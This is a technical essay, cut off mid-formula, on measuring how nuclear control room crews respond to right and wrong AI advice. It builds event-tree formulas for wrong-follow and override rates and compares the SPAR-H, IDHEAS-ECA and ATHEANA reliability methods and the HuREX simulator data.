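# Human performance data for AI-assisted nuclear operation: what is missing and how to collect it

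## How nuclear safety analysis counts human error, and why its figures for AI assistance are placeholders

Human reliability analysis (HRA) is the part of nuclear safety analysis that identifies the human errors that matter and estimates their probability. Its basic quantity is the human error probability (HEP), which is the number of errors divided by the number of opportunities for that error, for a defined task in defined conditions. For conventional control rooms, analysts can draw on decades of data from plant events and simulator exercises. They have almost no such data for operators who work with an AI adviser, a system that gives information, diagnoses or recommendations but does not act on the plant. The figures for AI assistance in current analyses are illustrative parameters, which are numbers used to show how a model works, without data to support their values.

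### Who works in a control room

A shift crew of a few people runs a large power reactor. In the United States, reactor operators licensed by the regulator work the controls, and a senior reactor operator with a higher licence directs them. An engineer, called the shift technical advisor, monitors the plant's safety functions without working the controls. Other countries divide the roles differently but have a similar arrangement of operators and supervisors.

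Nearly everything the crew does follows a written procedure. After a reactor trip, the rapid shutdown that comes early in most emergencies, a supervisor reads the emergency procedure aloud step by step. An operator repeats each instruction, checks the indication or moves the control, and reports back. For important steps, a colleague confirms that the operator has the right switch before anything moves. An error therefore affects the plant only if several people following a written procedure miss it, and analysts give credit for this when they estimate the probability of error. An AI adviser makes that credit harder to justify, because if the whole crew reads the same recommendation on the same screen, the colleague's check is no longer independent of the operator's mistake.

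### From a tube rupture to a probability

HEPs feed into a probabilistic safety assessment (PSA), called a probabilistic risk assessment in the United States. A PSA combines equipment failures and human errors to estimate accident frequencies. *AI and Operational Boundaries* (Bye, 2026) describes the core of a PSA using three questions from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC): what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences are. A PSA is built from event trees and fault trees (Picoco and Rychkov, 2023). An event tree starts with something going wrong and branches at each safety function that may succeed or fail. A fault tree breaks one such failure down into its causes, such as a stuck valve or a dead battery. A human error that appears in either tree is called a human failure event, and its HEP is the probability the analyst assigns to it.

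A steam generator tube rupture is a good example because the outcome depends heavily on how quickly the crew acts. In a pressurised water reactor, thousands of thin tubes separate the radioactive water that cools the core from the clean water that becomes steam. When a tube breaks, reactor water leaks into the steam side and can escape into the open air through relief valves. Emergency pumps keep the core covered, but they also feed the leak. The crew has to recognise the rupture, work out which steam generator has it, isolate that generator, and then cool and depressurise the reactor until the leak stops.

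Analysts must decide what counts as one error before they can assign it a probability. *From Checklists to Chatbots* (Hildebrandt and Arigi, 2025) describes work at the Institute for Energy Technology (IFE) in Halden, Norway, in which a large language model (LLM) analysed a steam generator tube rupture using IDHEAS-ECA, an HRA method of the NRC. The model listed six human failure events with time windows, including 15 minutes to diagnose the rupture and a window from 10 to 25 minutes after the start to isolate the steam generator. These timings came from the model's training data and do not describe an actual plant. Two experts in the method thought the model had divided the events too finely. They said that analysts commonly treat cooling and depressurising as a single event, because the crew alternates between the two, and that this event already covered the last two on the list. Each way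 of dividing the response gives a different count of opportunities for error, and so a different HEP.

Hildebrandt (2026), in *Knowledge Requirements, Agentic Architectures, and Prompt Evolution for LLM-Supported Human Reliability Analysis*, takes one event from the same accident through the method's steps. The event is a failure to diagnose the rupture and enter the right response path. Its critical task is to recognise the pattern of indications and select the procedure that applies. The analyst then considers how the crew could fail at each mental function the task needs:

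- detection: the operators miss abnormal radiation or water level readings;
- understanding: they take the pattern for a less severe disturbance;
- decision-making: they choose the wrong procedure path under time pressure;
- action execution: they choose correctly and slip in carrying it out.

A fifth function, coordination between teams, may not apply; the experts who reviewed the earlier analysis noted that a tube rupture typically does not need it. They also noted that analysts usually credit only the cues named in the procedures, even where an alert operator would have noticed something sooner. Hildebrandt requires evidence for each entry, such as an alarm list, a procedure excerpt or a simulator log. Under this method, the analyst also considers whether the crew could fail by doing everything correctly but too late.

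Hildebrandt's example does not calculate a number, so the figures here are invented to show the last step. Suppose the four failures have probabilities of 0.002, 0.01, 0.003 and 0.001, and the probability of running out of time is 0.005. The crew succeeds only if it avoids all five, so the HEP is 1 − (0.998 × 0.99 × 0.997 × 0.999 × 0.995), or about 0.021. If tube ruptures happen once in 500 reactor-years, a rupture with a failed response happens about once in 24,000 reactor-years. The PSA then multiplies that frequency by the probabilities of the equipment failures that would have to follow before the core was damaged. Doubling the HEP doubles the frequency of every accident sequence that includes the failed response.

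### What moves the probability

A human error probability (HEP) applies to particular conditions. A condition that raises or lowers it is called a performance shaping factor (PSF), or a performance influencing factor in IDHEAS-ECA. Available time is the clearest example, since a crew with 40 minutes to isolate a steam generator can recover from a misread gauge, while a crew with 15 minutes may not. Other standard factors include stress, complexity, training, the quality of procedures and the design of displays. In the simpler methods, each factor multiplies a base probability, so a multiplier of 5 raises 0.002 to 0.01.

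Nuclear AI Wiki's *Performance Shaping Factors* says the standard factors have decades of empirical grounding. This is a fair contrast with AI, but it slightly overstates the evidence. In the related field of control room design, the NRC (2022) acknowledged that much of the basis for its human factors guidance came from other domains, such as aviation and defence, and only a limited amount from empirical studies in a nuclear setting. Its remedy was to collect more data using simulators.

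Researchers can collect human performance data on three kinds of simulator. A full-scope simulator replicates a real control room and runs on a model of the whole plant, and licensed crews train on it. Its tasks are close to real work, but simulator hours and licensed crews are both scarce. A generic simulator models a type of plant without copying any one control room, so researchers can change the displays and bring in operators from several sites. A simplified simulator, or microworld, reduces the plant to a small model with an interface that students can learn quickly. Researchers can run far more trials on it, but it is harder to show that the results apply to professionals.

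An AI adviser can introduce automation bias, the tendency to accept automated output, or to take the absence of a warning as reassurance, without enough checking. For example, a crew might isolate steam generator B because the adviser names it as the ruptured one, even though the radiation monitor indicates A. CSET's *Summary of “AI Safety and Automation Bias”* describes this kind of error, in which people follow a system despite contrary evidence in front of them. Automation bias can also cause errors of omission, as when nobody opens the full alarm list because an AI alarm filter shows nothing unusual. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, argues that even highly accurate systems have this effect, because experts verify less on their own and become less likely to notice when the automation fails. He is writing about people who review safety documents over hours or weeks, while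 a control room crew has minutes, so the size of the effect may well differ between the two.

Trust calibration is how closely a person's reliance on a system matches its actual reliability, case by case. When engineers ask whether an AI system deserves trust, they usually mean whether its answers are good, which Bye prefers to call trustworthiness. This is separate from a user's trust, since people can trust a system that gives wrong answers and distrust one that is always right. Suppose an adviser diagnoses single faults well but does badly when two things have failed at once. An operator who accepts its advice on single faults and checks it closely on combined faults is well calibrated. An operator who gives it the same moderate trust every time is not well calibrated, even if that trust matches the adviser's average accuracy.

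### The missing figures

The clearest statement of the gap is in *Nuclear AI Wiki* (Hildebrandt, 2026), a public knowledge base condensed from six reports by Michael Hildebrandt of IFE on AI agents in nuclear operation. The fifth report works through three established human reliability analysis methods, all of which he thinks need extending before they can handle AI advice. The wiki's summary, *Report 5*, describes every quantitative value in the report as illustrative because no empirical data from nuclear AI evaluations existed as of April 2026. Where current analyses contain values for AI-related factors, those values are based on analogy with other fields or on expert judgement.

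It is easy to see where the missing numbers would go. In Nuclear AI Wiki's *PSA Integration*, each decision that AI advice influences has four branches in the event tree, because the advice is right or wrong and the operator follows it or overrides it. Two of the branches lead to potential error. The probability of the first depends on the correct-override rate, the share of correct recommendations that the crew rejects. The other depends on the wrong-follow rate, the share of wrong recommendations that the crew acts on. Write p for the probability that the advice is right, o for the correct-override rate and f for the wrong-follow rate. If both of those branches end in failure, then

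HEP = p × o + (1 − p) × f

Suppose the adviser is right 94% of the time, a figure Bye mentions as one AI engineers might quote, and crews reject correct advice 0.5% of the time. If they follow wrong advice 10% of the time, the HEP is about 0.011, roughly half the invented 0.021 for the unaided crew. If they follow it 70% of the time, the HEP is about 0.047, more than twice the unaided figure. Whether the same software makes the plant safer therefore depends on how often crews follow wrong advice, which the analyst has had to guess.

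The formula understates how often a crew using the adviser would fail in a real control room. After rejecting a wrong diagnosis, the crew still has to find the right one, perhaps with less time left, and it can also make a mistake when acting on a correct diagnosis. Bye considers 94% far too low for nuclear process control, where he puts the required failure rates nearer one in a million. That standard suits a system on which safety directly depends. HEPs in a PSA are commonly between one in a thousand and one in ten, so for a purely advisory system, much depends on how the crew responds to the 6% of diagnoses that are wrong.

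Hildebrandt's wiki names the adviser's reliability and the operators' automation bias as the two factors that dominate the uncertainty in PSA results. This is plausible and consistent with the arithmetic above, but it comes from a preliminary analysis with illustrative inputs, and almost any factor will dominate if its assumed range is wide enough. Until there are data, the wiki recommends using pessimistic values for both factors and checking whether the adviser still brings a net benefit. This is a sensible screen, but without measurements nobody can be sure which values are pessimistic.

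Nuclear AI Wiki describes the missing data in two ways. *Build vs. Assess Gap* says there are no empirical data on human-AI interaction in nuclear contexts, a claim that a single relevant experiment would refute. *Human Reliability Analysis* says only that data are missing on human error rates with LLM advisers in nuclear settings, which is much harder to refute. The narrower claim is the safer starting point. The wiki's exact wording should not be relied on too heavily, because it is a condensation and contains errors. For example, it gives NUREG-2199 as the source document for IDHEAS-ECA, while Hildebrandt's own conference paper gives NUREG-2256. Later sections test both claims against the error databases, the simulator experiments and the evidence from other fields.

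Hildebrandt's wiki lists three new human failure events: following incorrect AI advice, overriding correct advice, and failing to detect a hallucination, which is false content that an LLM presents as fact. Bye, his colleague at IFE, doubts that AI support brings failure modes that earlier automation did not. He argues that the human's role towards the technology is what matters, and that HRA methods that start from the human should still work. He has a point, since an operator who acts on a hallucination has followed incorrect advice, which is already on the list. If he is right, older experiments on automation become more useful as evidence, but they would still not show how often operators follow wrong advice when a system justifies it fluently and confidently.

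### Where plants use AI in late 2026

Most AI in nuclear plants today handles documents. The largest deployment is NIVA, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant, which Atomic Canyon (2026) opened in August to North American plants that belong to the industry's main technical and trade bodies. According to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*, one of its two assistants answers plain-language questions using regulatory and industry documents, and the other searches records of past plant events. IEEE Spectrum, quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026), reported in October that nearly all 94 US reactors had received an offer to bring AI into their operations this year and that most had accepted. Plants also use AI to sort staff defect reports and draft paperwork, but none of these tools controls a reactor.

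Plants use AI for more than paperwork, however. Nuclearn (2026), a vendor, launched a product in July that combines sensor data with work history and procedures to help engineers diagnose equipment alarms in real time. The company says the product is in use at several plants and speeds up diagnosis, but does not say by how much. Its users are engineers, not the operators at the controls. Bye makes the same distinction between work inside the control loop, where people and systems influence the plant's state in real time, and work outside it, where engineers usually have time to check. But work outside the loop can still affect operators. A maintenance mistake can leave a hidden fault that surfaces only when the crew needs the equipment, and a tool for searching past events becomes a control room adviser once someone connects it to a system that gives operators live advice.

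Several projects are moving in that direction. Atomic Canyon plans to pilot a troubleshooting assistant later this year. Enlit's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems* describes a tool built by Argonne National Laboratory in which diagnostic software identifies a fault and an LLM explains it to the operators. Nuclearn and the simulator company GSE Solutions are putting AI into plant simulators for operator training, as Halldale's *AI Comes to Nuclear Plant Operator Simulators* reports. Participants in an OECD Nuclear Energy Agency project considered AI that would justify running a plant closer to its operating limits, and insisted on diverse and redundant barriers around it, according to ANS's *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry*. IFE's programme for an October 2026 meeting includes a talk on reducing operators' over-reliance on AI support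 in main control rooms (IFE, 2025).

Bye accepts AI in the control room only if designers test the human and the AI together, in simulated conditions, before a plant relies on them. Such a test would produce the rates that the PSA lacks if the AI sometimes gave wrong advice and someone counted how the crew responded.

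## Which numbers have to be measured

A simulator test that counted crews' responses to wrong advice would supply one of the missing numbers. A PSA needs several others, and some affect the result far more than others do. An analyst can find out which by drawing an event tree for a single decision made with AI advice and varying one quantity at a time.

### One advised decision

Take the tube rupture again. The adviser names steam generator B as the ruptured one, and the crew has to isolate the right generator in time. The outcome depends on whether the advice is right, whether the crew follows it, and whether a crew that rejects it can recover by finding the right generator unaided. Four quantities describe this:

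- a is the probability that the advice is wrong, or 1 − p in the earlier formula;
- f is the wrong-follow rate;
- o is the correct-override rate;
- h is the unaided HEP, the crew's probability of error on the same task with no adviser.

The earlier formula left out the diagnosis a crew makes on its own after rejecting advice. The simplest assumption is that the crew then errs at rate h, the same as a crew with no adviser. Two further assumptions are that a crew always succeeds when it follows right advice and always fails when it follows wrong advice. The table applies these three assumptions to the four branches in Nuclear AI Wiki, with invented values of h = 0.01, f = 0.3 and o = 0.1.

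| Branch | Probability of the branch | Probability of failure within it | Contribution to P if a = 0.05 | Contribution to P if a = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice wrong, crew follows | a × f | 1 | 0.01500 | 0.00300 |
| Advice wrong, crew rejects | a × (1 − f) | h | 0.00035 | 0.00007 |
| Advice right, crew follows | (1 − a) × (1 − o) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Advice right, crew rejects | (1 − a) × o | h | 0.00095 | 0.00099 |
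| Total | 1 | | 0.0163 | 0.0041 |

Adding the branches gives P, the HEP for a crew with an adviser:

P = a[f + (1 − f)h] + (1 − a)oh

With an adviser that is wrong 5% of the time, this crew does worse than it would alone (0.0163 against 0.01). With one that is wrong 1% of the time, it makes fewer than half as many errors as it would alone. Setting P equal to h gives the break-even point:

a = h(1 − o) / [f + (1 − f)h − oh]

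For these values the break-even point is 2.9%. If training or a better display cut f from 0.3 to 0.05, it would rise to 15.4%, so a much less accurate adviser would still help.

### How much each unknown matters

Most of P comes from wrong advice that the crew follows, which accounts for 92% of it when a is 0.05 and 74% when a is 0.01. This contribution equals a × f. At a = 0.05, a 10% error in a or f changes P by about 9%, while the same error in o or h changes it by less than 1%. P is less sensitive to o than to f because o appears only multiplied by h, which is small, while f also appears on its own. With a still at 0.05, P would be about 0.025 if the crew rejected all right advice and about 0.051 if it followed all wrong advice.

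In this formula, a and f affect the result almost equally, but f, the wrong-follow rate, is harder to measure. Engineers can estimate a by running the adviser on recorded or simulated cases with no crew present. To measure f, they have to observe people responding to wrong advice. This rate probably varies with a, since crews may check a usually reliable adviser less. It is therefore the most important number to measure in a simulator study.

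The ranking depends on the assumptions, but the one that right advice always leads to success matters little. If a crew following right advice still turned the wrong switch once in a thousand times, P at a = 0.01 would rise from 0.0041 to about 0.0050, and the break-even point would fall to 2.7%.

The assumption that a rejecting crew errs at rate h matters much more. A crew may reject right advice because it has already settled on the wrong generator, and it will then fail far more often than an average crew. In the extreme case, every crew that would have gone wrong alone rejects the right advice, and the last branch contributes (1 − a)h instead of (1 − a)oh. P at a = 0.01 becomes 0.013, so crews do slightly worse with the adviser than without it, even though it is right 99% of the time. An experimenter who counts rejections of right advice therefore also has to record what each crew did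 next.

### SPAR-H and the origin of its multipliers

Analysts would normally put such effects into a PSA through an established HRA method, and Hildebrandt works through three. The simplest is SPAR-H (Standardized Plant Analysis Risk-Human Reliability Analysis), whose current version dates from Gertman (2005), *The SPAR-H Human Reliability Analysis Method*. The analyst starts from an HEP of 0.01 for diagnosis and 0.001 for action, then multiplies each by values for eight performance shaping factors. Whaley, Kelly and colleagues (2011), in *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance*, tell analysts to calculate the two parts separately and add them. For example, a tube rupture diagnosis with high stress (a multiplier of 2) and moderate complexity (also 2) would have an HEP of 0.04. An action under high stress adds 0.002, for a total of 0.042.

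The method's documentation did not clearly explain where these numbers came from. *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* (Boring and Blackman, 2007) traces many of them to THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, a 1983 handbook with tables of HEPs for tasks such as reading a meter or choosing a switch. The 0.01 is THERP's median HEP for a control room diagnosis within 30 minutes. The 0.001 matches an estimate for operating a switch by mistake in a 1975 reactor safety study.

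Other values took more interpretation. THERP has no factor for complexity, so the developers used its figures for crews facing several alarms at once and treated six alarms as a highly complex task. They found little evidence on fitness for duty, and in the 1995 version they chose a deliberately cautious multiplier of 25. They likened poor crew dynamics to poor training or missing procedures and gave it the same multiplier, 10. By 2005 a broader factor called work processes had replaced crew dynamics, and poor work processes had a multiplier of 2 for diagnosis and 5 for action. Many of the multipliers below 1, which give credit for good conditions, came from expert judgement.

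One existing multiplier nearly covers wrong AI advice. SPAR-H assigns 50 to an interface with missing or misleading information, and Whaley and colleagues include inaccurate instrumentation in that category. An analyst could reasonably apply it today to a crew that has received a wrong recommendation, which would give a diagnosis HEP of 0.5, or a wrong-follow rate of about half. But THERP has no entry for misleading interfaces. According to Boring and Blackman, SPAR-H's developers instead used THERP's worst interface figure, 0.05, which describes a manual control that works against what people expect. That is 50 times the ordinary rate for an action, and they applied the same multiplier to diagnosis. A figure derived from badly designed controls is weak evidence about how crews respond to a recommendation that comes with reasons.

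Some of the older parameters also rest on judgement, so it would be unfair to dismiss the AI parameters for that reason alone. However, analysts can trace many of the older ones to a tabulated task and argue about whether the task was a good match. The values proposed for AI advice have no comparable starting point in nuclear work.

### Why one multiplier for trust fails

Hildebrandt proposes two additional multipliers in Nuclear AI Wiki's *SPAR-H*, one for the AI system's reliability and one for trust calibration. His Nuclear AI Wiki summary of the fifth report lists two more factors, how well the AI and the operator communicate and whether the recommendation is correct. Correctness is also a branch in his event tree, so an analyst who used it in both places would count it twice. Whaley and colleagues similarly warn against rating a task as both short of time and complex when one is only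 a side effect of the other.

A more serious problem with the trust multiplier is that it changes with the adviser's error rate even when the crew's behavior stays the same. In the worked example, with f and o unchanged, the ratio of P to h is 1.63 when the adviser is wrong 5% of the time and 0.41 when it is wrong 1% of the time. An analyst who measured the ratio with one adviser and applied it to another could mistake a harmful system for a helpful one.

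The ratio also depends on the task. With a = 0.05 and the same crew behaviour, it is 0.28 for a hard task with an unaided HEP of 0.1, and about 15 for an easy one with an unaided HEP of 0.001. Following wrong advice adds roughly a × f to the HEP however good the crew is on its own, whereas a multiplier would make the effect proportional to the unaided HEP. An adviser is therefore most likely to help with decisions that crews find hard and to do harm on those they already get right.

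Hildebrandt's separate multiplier for reliability does not solve this, because greater trust can raise or lower P depending on how often the adviser is wrong, and no fixed multiplier for trust can do both. Suppose a crew comes to trust its adviser more, so that f rises from 0.3 to 0.5 and o falls from 0.1 to 0.02. If the adviser is wrong 5% of the time, P rises from 0.0163 to 0.0254. If it is wrong 0.1% of the time, P falls from 0.0013 to 0.0007.

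An analyst who used trust calibration as the factor would rate it poor in the first case and good in the second, but would need to know how often the crew follows wrong advice (f) and how often it rejects right advice (o) to do so. With those two rates, the formula gives P directly. Nuclear AI Wiki's *Trust Calibration* treats over-trust and under-trust as separate failures. These correspond to f and o, and researchers should measure and report the two rates separately.

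### Earlier actions, advice and response

The formula covers one decision, but a crew makes many during an accident, and an error in one can make an error in the next more likely. Analysts call this dependence, and in SPAR-H it can be zero, low, moderate, high or complete. The analyst chooses a level based on whether the same crew performs both actions, how close together they are in time and place, and whether new cues appear in between. At high dependence, an HEP of P becomes (1 + P)/2, so 0.01 rises to about 0.5.

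Whaley and colleagues trace dependence to mindset, a mistaken picture of the plant that persists from one action to the next. They regard dependence between human failure events as the exception, and say that any source of information can break it if the information is enough to correct the mistake.

An AI adviser can help a crew recover from a mistake, but it can also strengthen the mistake. Suppose the crew has isolated the wrong steam generator and must choose which one to use for cooling the reactor. An adviser working directly from the radiation monitors may contradict the crew and give it a chance to recover. An adviser that also uses the crew's log or the wording of the operator's question may repeat the mistake, and the crew will then think it has independent confirmation. The probability of a second error depends on whether the earlier action was right, whether the advice is right,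 and how the crew responds to the advice. Hildebrandt points out that SPAR-H's dependence model links only the earlier action and the current one.

The quantities a, f and o each need two values, one after a correct action and one after a mistake. After a mistake, right advice contradicts what the crew believes, so o is likely to be higher. When wrong advice agrees with the mistake, f is also likely to be higher.

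Hildebrandt calls this a fundamental limitation of SPAR-H. The worksheet does have this limitation, but an event tree can represent the earlier action, the advice and the response as separate branches. Whaley and colleagues also already allow analysts to depart from the dependence table if they justify it. The NRC's newer IDHEAS dependency model is a better fit, because the analyst works out how a first failure changes the context of later actions, and advice can be part of that context. Either approach still requires the doubled set of rates, which tests of isolated decisions will not provide.

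### IDHEAS-ECA

The reference document for the second method, which the first tube rupture example used, is NUREG-2256, NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*. In this method, Pc is the combined probability of the mental failures and Pt is the probability of running out of time.

The method has 20 performance influencing factors. Three of them set a base HEP: how available and reliable the information is, how familiar the scenario is, and how complex the task is. The other 17 carry weights that adjust it. Baweja, Coles and colleagues (2023), in *Human Reliability Analysis Methods for Calculating Effects of Performance Influencing Factors*, give the rule, in which W is the weight of each adjusting factor and Re is a recovery factor for errors that people catch in time:

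HEP = base HEP × [1 + sum of (W − 1)] / Re

With a base HEP of 0.01 and weights of 2 and 3, adding each weight's excess over 1 gives a multiplier of 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 and an HEP of 0.04 before recovery. Multiplying the weights, as in SPAR-H, would give 0.06. Baweja and colleagues interviewed eight developers and researchers of HRA methods about such choices. The developers held no strong views and generally said that the form of their own model, often multiplication, was historical convention. Published studies on the question seemed to favour addition, and the review called for more data. The same uncertainty would apply to a new factor for AI advice, so experimenters should vary that factor both alone and together with others, such as time pressure.

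Hildebrandt proposes four new failure modes in Nuclear AI Wiki's *IDHEAS-ECA*:

- alert fatigue, under detection: after many messages of little value, operators stop attending to the adviser and miss one that matters;
- mode confusion, under understanding: operators misjudge what the system is doing or how confident it is;
- automation bias, under decision-making: operators follow a wrong recommendation without evaluating it;
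- reconciliation failure, under teamwork: operators accept or dismiss advice that conflicts with their own view, without investigating the conflict.

He considers IDHEAS-ECA the easiest of the three methods to extend, because its teamwork function already models how crew members interact and the adviser can be treated as one more member. The published method has no such function. Its fifth function is interteam coordination, which the NRC limits to interaction between separate teams, such as the control room crew and operators in the plant. The other four functions cover interaction within a crew. The wiki may have taken the word "teamwork" from NUREG-2114, an earlier NRC literature review, which uses it.

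This removes Hildebrandt's main reason for preferring the method, but the method can still accommodate an adviser. The NRC includes information sharing and peer checking within detection, understanding, decision-making and action, and an adviser affects all of these. The method could also account for wrong advice through its factor for information availability and reliability, since a wrong recommendation is unreliable information. This would require no new failure mode, but it would require a base HEP for a crew that has received a wrong recommendation, which is the same quantity as f + (1 − f)h.

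### ATHEANA

The third method, A Technique for Human Event Analysis (ATHEANA), is mainly a way to search for dangerous situations. NRC (2000) designed it to cover errors of commission, in which people do something harmful, as well as failures to act. The analyst starts from the expected course of an accident and looks for deviations that would make a wrong action look right. Such a situation is called an error-forcing context.

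Hildebrandt argues in Nuclear AI Wiki's *ATHEANA* that wrong AI advice can create an error-forcing context, a situation that makes operator error likely. A fluent recommendation makes a wrong action seem authoritative, and an LLM may also agree with a mistake the operator has already made. The analyst would ask which plant conditions could make the adviser wrong, how its advice would fit the crew's expectations, and what might lead the crew to follow it. In a tube rupture, for example, the radiation monitor on the ruptured generator might be out of service. The adviser would then rely on water levels and might name the wrong generator, and the crew would find this harder to reject without a radiation reading to contradict it.

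A single adviser can therefore have many wrong-follow rates. The Nuclear AI Wiki page on shaping factors adds that wrong recommendations are more dangerous when they are specific than when they are vague. Averaging f over easily spotted errors would understate the risk from plausible ones. An ATHEANA search is a good way to choose which errors to test.

The search for error-forcing contexts can also be too broad. ATHEANA defines such a context as one in which human error is likely, but an NRC advisory committee found that another chapter allowed contexts too weak to make errors any more likely. An analyst could similarly label every wrong recommendation as error-forcing, but whether a particular one deserves the label depends on how often crews follow it.

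Hildebrandt describes ATHEANA as qualitative to semi-quantitative. A later NRC user's guide includes a way to estimate HEPs, but it relies on expert judgment, so it would not replace a measured f. In *HRA Methods Compared for AI-Assisted Operations*, another page of the wiki, he recommends using ATHEANA to find dangerous scenarios, IDHEAS-ECA to analyse how the crew could fail in them, and SPAR-H to produce the HEP. The first two steps are sensible, but using SPAR-H for the last would bring back the trust multiplier. It would be better to put measured values of a, f and o into the event tree and use SPAR-H or IDHEAS-ECA only for h, the unaided HEP, which they were built to estimate.

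### The parameters to measure

Four more quantities can change the result enough to need measuring. All the figures below are invented and continue the worked example.

An adviser can fail by giving no advice when the crew needs it. The formula leaves this out because there is no recommendation to follow or reject. Stein describes the resulting error in document review with the phrase "Silence is read as evidence". If the adviser stayed silent in 2% of events and crews then erred 20% of the time, P at a = 0.01 would rise from 0.0041 to 0.0080. A study that tests only wrong recommendations would miss these errors.

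The time a crew spends detecting a wrong recommendation leaves less time for the right diagnosis. SPAR-H multiplies the error rate by 10 when time is barely adequate. If that applied to crews that rejected wrong advice late, their error rate would be 0.1 instead of 0.01, and P at a = 0.05 would rise from 0.0163 to about 0.019. Researchers should record the whole distribution of detection times, because IDHEAS-ECA needs distributions to calculate Pt and an average would not show how long the slow crews took.

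When an operator follows wrong advice, a second crew member may catch the mistake. If a colleague caught it in time in half of all cases, P at a = 0.05 would fall to 0.0088, and the adviser would bring a small benefit instead of a loss. But a colleague who has read the same recommendation may share the error. Whaley and colleagues say dependence between an operator and a checker is likely if they know and trust each other and the check does not use a form. A wrong-follow rate measured on whole crews already includes the effect of colleagues, so an analyst who gave separate credit for a second checker would count that effect twice.

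Crews may also lose skill if they seldom make a diagnosis without help. The unaided HEP would then rise over months or years, and a one-day experiment could not detect the increase. If the unaided HEP doubled to 0.02, P at a = 0.01 would rise only to 0.0051, but the crew would make twice as many errors whenever the adviser was out of service. The fair comparison is with the unaided HEP from before the plant introduced the adviser, because the crew's loss of skill would otherwise make the adviser look more beneficial.

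| Quantity | What to count | Where it enters the calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice (a) | Wrong recommendations divided by all recommendations, for each type of event | Sets how often wrong advice reaches the crew |
| Wrong-follow rate (f) | Wrong recommendations acted on, divided by wrong recommendations shown | Multiplies a to give the largest contribution in the worked example |
| Correct-override rate (o) | Right recommendations rejected, divided by right recommendations shown | Limits the benefit of right advice |
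| Unaided HEP (h) | Errors divided by opportunities, on the same tasks with no adviser | Baseline for judging benefit or harm |
| Error rate after rejection | Errors divided by rejections, counted separately for right and wrong advice | Replaces h in the two rejection branches |
| Silent failure to advise | Events with no advice when it was due, divided by all events where it was due; also the crew's error rate in those events | Adds a branch with no recommendation |
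| Time to detect a wrong recommendation | Minutes from the recommendation to the crew's rejection or correction of it, including crews that never detect it | Reduces the time left, and so raises Pt or the error rate after rejection |
| Recovery by a second crew member | Followed wrong recommendations that a colleague corrects in time, divided by all those followed | Reduces the contribution of a × f if f describes single operators |
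| Loss of unaided skill | Change in h for the same crews after months of work with the adviser | Raises the error rate after rejection and during outages of the adviser |

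## What the existing human error databases contain

The main programmes that count operators' errors in nuclear simulators are HuREX in South Korea, and SACADA and SHEEP in the United States. Operators did not work with an AI adviser in any of the data sets described below, so these data cannot provide the wrong-follow rate or the correct-override rate. They can provide parts of the unaided HEP, and some evidence on how long crews take and how often crews catch mistakes.

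### Licensed crews on full-scope simulators

The Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI) developed HuREX, the Human Reliability Data Extraction framework, to obtain HEPs from recordings of licensed crews in training. *Simulator Data Analysis to Inform Digitalized Environment Impacts on Human Reliability* (Park, Boring and Ulrich, 2024), written for the NRC, describes the HuREX data from digital control rooms. The data come from 165 training records made between 2017 and 2019 on full-scope simulators of the APR-1400, a large Korean pressurised water reactor with screen-based controls and computerised procedures. The records cover 20 scenarios, of which eight are abnormal events and 12 are emergencies. Tube ruptures account for 37 of the records.

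KAERI's analysts divide a crew's work into 22 generic task types. Eight involve gathering information, such as reading a value or judging a trend. Six involve planning and giving instructions, three interpreting the situation, and four carrying out actions. The last is operating equipment when no procedure calls for it. For the other 21, the analysts count one opportunity for error each time the procedure calls for the task.

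An error in HuREX is an "unsafe act", behaviour that could harm plant safety directly or indirectly. A departure from the procedure is at first only a candidate error. *Findings from APR1400 Human Reliability Data Analysis* (Kim, Park and Presley) counts it as an error if it leads to a wrong equipment operation, a wrong change of procedure step or a wrong communication with people outside the control room. For example, an operator who opens the wrong screen but soon finds the right one has not made an error in this sense.

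This definition only partly suits AI advice. If a crew isolated the wrong steam generator on an adviser's recommendation, analysts would record an unsafe act, but they would record nothing if the crew read the recommendation and ignored it. Calculating the wrong-follow rate requires both cases, so a HuREX study with an adviser would have to log every recommendation as a separate opportunity.

The amount of data varies greatly between tasks. Crews made 27 errors in 22,792 information tasks, but the recordings contain only 213 tasks in which crews interpreted the situation, with one error. Only 12 of the 213 were diagnoses, and all 12 were correct. Park and colleagues' example of a diagnosis is a crew discussing which steam generator is faulted, which is the decision in the worked example. From the 12 successes they calculate a 90% interval for the diagnosis HEP of about 0.0002 to 0.145. The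 interval is so wide that it includes the HEPs of both the hard task, on which the less accurate adviser in the worked example helped, and the easy task, on which it did harm.

Analysts can build an HEP for a whole human failure event from these small tasks. *The EMBRACE Methodology for Human Reliability Analysis* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes KAERI's own HRA method, in which the analyst lists the tasks on the crew's path and adds up their error probabilities, each weighted for poor conditions. The analyst then multiplies the sum by the probability that nobody catches the error, and adds the probability of running out of time.

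In an invented example, a crew makes ten indicator checks, one diagnosis and two transfers to another procedure, and the supervisor directs four valve operations that an operator carries out. EMBRACE's base error probabilities for these tasks sum to about 0.030, or about 0.021 if we also assume that crews fail to catch 70% of errors. The two transfers contribute 38% of the sum and the diagnosis only 7%, because crews reach most diagnoses by following procedures. An analyst who modelled the effect of AI advice only on the task labelled "diagnosis" would miss its effect on which procedure the crew chooses.

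The base values are uncertain, even though they are given to three significant figures. For moving to another step in a procedure, Kim and colleagues gave a base error probability of 0.0216 in 2021, while EMBRACE has 0.00562. For dynamic control, in which an operator keeps adjusting equipment as the plant responds, the values are 0.0344 and 0.0149. Both sets come from APR-1400 crews in HuREX. They may differ because each analysis separates the base rate from the effect of poor conditions in its own way. In *Hybrid Variable Selection for Estimating Nominal HEPs and PIF Multipliers*, Kim, Park and Presley (2023) had to choose among many recorded conditions before they could estimate base rates or multipliers. Analysts should take both from the same source.

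HuREX is stronger on time. APR-1400 crews took 8.2 minutes on average from the reactor trip to the end of the diagnostic procedure, against 5.8 minutes in an older database of analogue control rooms. Kim and colleagues attribute the delay to the computerised procedure, in which operators have to click every instruction they complete. EMBRACE calculates the probability of running out of time as

Pt = 1 − Φ[ln(Ta / Tr) / 0.34]

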